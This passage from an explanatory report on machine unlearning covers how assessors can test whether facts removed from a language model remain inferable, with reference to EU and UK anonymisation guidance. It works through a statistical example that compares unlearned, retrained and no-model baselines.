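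Hiding the probabilities is easy, and in Chen's tests it was an effective defense when only the predicted label was shown, but not when the label's probability was shown too. Gao and colleagues object that stopping one attack doesn't show that others will fail. They point out that differential privacy with strong parameters can provably prevent every attack of the kinds they define. That protection has to cover all the releases together, and Cohen and colleagues cite problems for which this is much harder than protecting a single release.

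Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025), in *WARP*, propose a less demanding defence for approximate unlearning. Approximate methods usually change a model's parameters only slightly, so the difference between the models before and after unlearning is close to a record of what the developer removed. WARP hides the meaningful changes among irrelevant ones by altering the parameters further in ways that leave predictions on the retained data almost the same. In tests on image models, it reduced the attacker's advantage by up to 64% when the attacker could only query the models and by up to 92% when the attacker had their parameters, without loss of accuracy on the retained data. The method doesn't address what a comparison with a retrained model reveals.

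A stricter definition of deletion could also help. Cohen and colleagues note that any definition satisfied by perfect retraining allows differencing, but stricter ones, such as Garg's comparison of two worlds, rule out even publishing an exact total. The definition Cohen and colleagues propose requires that someone who has records removed learn nothing about the remaining data beyond what the first release and the removed records already reveal. The payroll totals meet this requirement, because the lawyer could already have subtracted her own 60,000 from the first total. Her former colleagues are therefore no more exposed to her, but anyone else who sees both totals can still work out her salary.

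The company could protect her by waiting until several people had joined or left before publishing a new total. Waiting seems to help less with a model, since Chen's attack still worked when removals and additions happened together. When Wu's team added unrelated text, up to ten times as much as they had removed, the adversary's success fell only slightly, and the cost of retraining more than doubled.

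## Setting a threshold and reaching a verdict

Suppose a developer has removed one fact about each of 200 people from a model. An adversary infers 46 of the facts from the unlearned model, 30 from a retrained one and 4 without any model. An assessor can calculate the excess over either baseline from these figures, but not how large an excess is acceptable. Statistical agencies have the same difficulty. Hawes and colleagues ask whether being 99% or 95% sure of someone's census answer, or no surer than a coin toss, counts as a disclosure if being 99.99999% sure does. They think there is typically no objective answer, and they want agencies to keep measuring a risk separate from deciding how much of it to accept. For unlearning, the assessor can measure the risk, but whoever has to answer for the harm should set the threshold. For personal data, regulators have already said a good deal about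 that threshold.

### What EU law treats as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so regulators have had to decide how unlikely identification must be for data to count as anonymous. They consider all the means that the holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, given the cost, the time, the available technology and any additional information. The remaining likelihood has to be insignificant, but the law doesn't set a percentage.

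The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explains this test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Public consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The draft revises three criteria from a 2014 opinion: singling out, linkability and inference. Data are safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about her, or draw a "specific and meaningful" inference about her. If the data fail any criterion, the holder has to investigate whether anyone could really identify a person. Inference matters most for a language model, which usually has no records to isolate or link.

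An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the data under test, and could not have come from general knowledge or population data. Someone might infer that Connor likes green because green is a popular colour, but that inference isn't meaningful because it relies on general knowledge. The data holder can trace an inference to find out whether it relies on a person's data. If the system is too opaque for that, the holder can regenerate the data, or retrain the model, without that person's records and check whether the inference still works.

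The 2014 opinion had no such limit and defined inference as deducing an attribute "with significant probability" from other attributes. Cohen, Altman and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations*, examined what this definition could mean as a rule for publishing data. On Dalenius's reading, it forbids every useful release. A weaker reading, from the statisticians Duncan and Lambert, allows a small change in belief. If Alice puts Bob's risk of cancer at 15% and the rule allows a relative change of one tenth, no study may move her estimate outside 13.5% to 16.5%, which rules out any finding that surprises its readers. Cohen, Altman and colleagues conclude, as Abowd and Hawes do, that a workable rule has to compare what people can infer with and without the individual's data.

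The EDPB's draft now makes the same comparison, which supports the retrained baseline for personal data. But it also assumes that whatever someone can still infer without a person's records comes from the general population. The Flores family is an exception, because the remaining clue, that Xavier is Wyatt's father, concerns only two people.

### When an AI model is anonymous

In December 2024 the EDPB applied the test to AI models in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. A model trained on personal data may be anonymous, but regulators have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training data from its parameters and the likelihood of obtaining them through queries are both insignificant "for any data subject". The EDPB adds that passing an attack test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test.

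The French regulator, CNIL, sets out a procedure in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). The developer first looks for signs of memorization, such as rare or duplicated training data. In most cases it then has to attack the model, starting with the easiest attacks. If an easy attack succeeds, the developer can stop and assume that all its training data are equally exposed, or try harder attacks to find out which kinds of data are exposed. In CNIL's example, a hospital extracts public text from its model with simple queries and has to decide whether to check the patient reports separately. CNIL also accepts that a system with robust safeguards might fall outside the GDPR even if the model inside it isn't anonymous. Suppression could therefore be enough for a hosted model, but not for one that people can download.

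The verdict also depends on who has the model. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. In its 2026 draft, the EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would bother to identify people, because motives are hard to prove and can change. A contractual ban on identifying people doesn't count as a legal prohibition.

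One exposed person can be enough to fail the test, but the attacker has to know which inference to trust. In the EDPB's example, an attacker tries to infer the salaries of everyone in a large organization. The method works for one employee, but the attacker can only guess which one, so the EDPB doesn't count this as a violation.

Making a model anonymous may not be enough to satisfy a request for erasure. Cohen (2024), in the lecture slides *Crypto & Law (part 1)*, considers what happens if everyone in the training data asks for deletion in turn. A developer who retrains after each request ends up with a model trained on no data. If the developer had instead used differential privacy, and the model counted as anonymous, the developer could keep a model trained on everyone's data. The US Federal Trade Commission went further than either approach when it made the company WW destroy any models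 built with data it had collected from children through one of its programs.

### The motivated intruder

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) requires the risk of identification to be "sufficiently remote". In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, it tells organizations to imagine a motivated and reasonably competent intruder who uses the internet, libraries, public records and AI chatbots, and questions people who might know more. If the data are valuable, organizations should also consider intruders with specialist skills or a willingness to break the law.

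The ICO uses singling out and linkability as its key indicators and discusses inference separately. An inference about an identifiable person, such as an estimate of a homeowner's income from the price of the house, is personal data even if it is wrong. But an educated guess at someone's identity isn't a disclosure, even if it is right, because the intruder needs a degree of certainty. If the ICO applied the same reasoning to inferred facts, it might disregard many of the adversary's 46 right answers, provided he was no more confident of them than of his 154 wrong ones.

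UK agencies also use intruder testing, in which people try to find disclosures in the data. *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* describes a structured test of this kind. Agencies run these tests partly because they may have to defend a refusal to release figures under freedom of information law, and a theoretical risk assessment often doesn't satisfy a court. According to guidance from the Government Analysis Function, which covers analysts across the UK government, agencies often use intruder testing when someone requests a specific figure, such as a single count.

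### From 46 right answers to a verdict

In the invented case, all 200 people asked the developer to remove their data, and the forget set contains everything the developer could find about them. The developer hosts the model and has retired the old version. Before the test, the assessor sets two conditions for a pass:

1. The excess over the retrained model must be below 5 percentage points, even at the upper end of its 95% interval.
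2. Nobody's fact may be reliably inferable from the unlearned model unless it is also reliably inferable from the retrained one. "Reliably" means that the adversary gets the same right answer in at least 19 of 20 attempts.

Another assessor might reasonably choose 2 points instead of 5. The first round allows one attempt per fact.

| Adversary's source | Right answers out of 200 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
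| Original model | 180 | 90% |
| Unlearned model | 46 | 23% |
| Retrained model | 30 | 15% |
| No model | 4 | 2% |

The excess over retraining is 8 points. If we treat the results for the two models as independent samples, the standard error is

√(0.23 × 0.77 / 200 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.039

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 7.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 15.6. But the samples aren't independent, because the adversary tried to infer the same 200 facts from both models. The assessor should match the results fact by fact:

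| | Right with retrained model | Wrong with retrained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right with unlearned model | 28 | 18 |
| Wrong with unlearned model | 2 | 152 |

The excess is still (18 − 2) / 200, or 8 points, but only the 20 facts on which the models differ contribute to it. The standard error is now

√(18 + 2 − 16² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.022

and the interval narrows to between 3.8 and 12.2 points. Matching doesn't always help this much. If the adversary had inferred only 7 facts from both models, about as many as chance would produce, the interval would have stayed at 0.4 to 15.6. Nobody can tell these cases apart from the totals alone, so the assessor has to keep the result for every fact.

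An average of 8 points could mean that everyone's fact became slightly easier to infer, or that 16 people's facts became certain and the rest didn't change. The assessor therefore runs a second round with 20 attempts per fact on each model. With the unlearned model, the adversary gives the same answer at least 19 times for 24 of the facts, and 22 of those answers are right. If he trusted only these consistent answers, he would be right 92% of the time. He infers 17 of the 22 facts just as reliably from the retrained model, but almost never infers the other five from it.

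The model fails both conditions. The upper end of the interval is 12.2 points, well above 5, and five people's facts are reliably exposed although retraining would have protected them. These five account for only about 2.5 of the 8 points, but they would probably be enough to fail the EDPB's test, since the adversary can tell which answers to trust. The developer needs a better unlearning method but doesn't have to remove supporting facts to protect these five. The other 17 facts pass under the retrained baseline. The people concerned should still hear that their facts can be inferred, because they may think removal made those facts secret.

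If the information to be removed were steps in making a weapon, the assessor would compare using the unlearned model with using no model. The excess would then be 21 points, and even the retrained model would fail, with an excess of 13.

Suppose a better method later exposes none of the 200 people. If the assessor drew them at random from 10,000 requests, up to 1.5% of the full group, or about 150 people, could still be exposed at 95% confidence. A sample therefore can't show that the risk is insignificant for every data subject. The developer could run the adversary on all 10,000, or at least on everyone with rare data or many supporting facts.

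### When nobody can afford to retrain

Testing the adversary without a model takes little effort and is sometimes enough to reach a verdict. A retrained model should help the adversary at least as much as no model does, so the excess over no model is normally an upper limit on the excess over retraining. If the excess over no model is below the threshold, the assessor doesn't need a retrained model. Here it is 21 points, which is above the threshold, so the assessor has to estimate how much of that a retrained model would also have given the adversary.

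| Substitute | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A copy of the model saved before the data arrived | What the adversary could infer from earlier training data | It lacks everything the model learned since, so the excess usually looks too large |
| Similar people who were never in the training data | How often he succeeds from general patterns alone | The model has no supporting facts about them, so the excess looks too large |
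| Invented people, with a small retrained copy | How much the method leaves behind, and what follows from known supporting facts | Facts added late in training may be easier to remove |
| Another developer's model that never saw the data | Roughly what a comparable model reveals | Its skill and training data differ, so the error can go either way |

The second substitute resembles an option in the EDPB's draft. When the original data are gone, the holder may argue that someone could have drawn the inference from general knowledge. If the adversary gives the right answer for 22 of 200 similar people who were never in the training data, the estimated excess is 12 points instead of 8. A control that makes the excess look too large can support a pass, but a failure against it may be due to the control itself. After such a failure, the assessor can try to trace the adversary's successful inferences.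 If a complete set of retained supporting facts explains an answer, that answer is weak evidence of leftover memory.

### What a report must state

UKAN's *Building disclosure scenarios* (2020) describes an intruder by their motivation, means, opportunity and the information they want. An unlearning report needs the same details, plus the comparison and the resources required. Cohen, Altman and colleagues would add that protection shouldn't depend on keeping the method secret, so the report should assume the intruder knows how the developer did the unlearning.

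| Item | Entry for the invented case |
| --- | --- |
| Target | One fact about each of 200 people, drawn at random from the removal requests |
| Baseline | A model retrained without any data about them; also no model |
| Adversary | A named language model with web access, 20 attempts per fact and knowledge of the unlearning method |
| Auxiliary information | Each person's name and one supporting fact |
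| Earlier releases | One hosted version, now retired; users may have saved its answers |
| Score with uncertainty | 8 points over retraining (3.8 to 12.2); 21 over no model (about 15 to 27); five people reliably exposed |
| Utility lost | Answers changed on 6% of unrelated facts nearby; no supporting facts removed |

The report should also be dated, because the verdict may not hold later. The ICO wants organizations to reassess the risk when new attacks or datasets appear, and before they give anyone new access. CNIL recommends regular checks and may order a developer to retrain or withdraw a model after a serious failure.

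### Results that look better than they are

Many testing mistakes make unlearning look more successful than it was, but most leave signs a reader can look for.

| Mistake | How it shows |
| --- | --- |
| The adversary is too weak | He also fails to infer the facts from the original model |
| He asks only direct questions, or asks once | His score rises with indirect questions or more attempts |
| Unlearning has damaged the model | It also fails on retained facts, or stops giving valid answers |
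| The retrained model still saw copies of the removed data | It reproduces their wording, or scores close to the original |
| Most of the facts are easy to guess | The excess is much larger among people whose answer is unusual |
| The assessor chose the threshold after seeing the results | No dated record of it exists from before the test |

A small sample can also hide a failure. Suppose the assessor had tested only 50 people, and the adversary had inferred 12 facts from the unlearned model and 8 from the retrained one. The excess would again be 8 points, but the interval for independent samples would run from about −8 to 24. A developer could then report "no significant difference from retraining", although the true excess might be as high as 24 points. The first condition prevents this because it applies to the upper end of the interval. Testing fewer people widens the interval, which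 makes the condition harder to meet.
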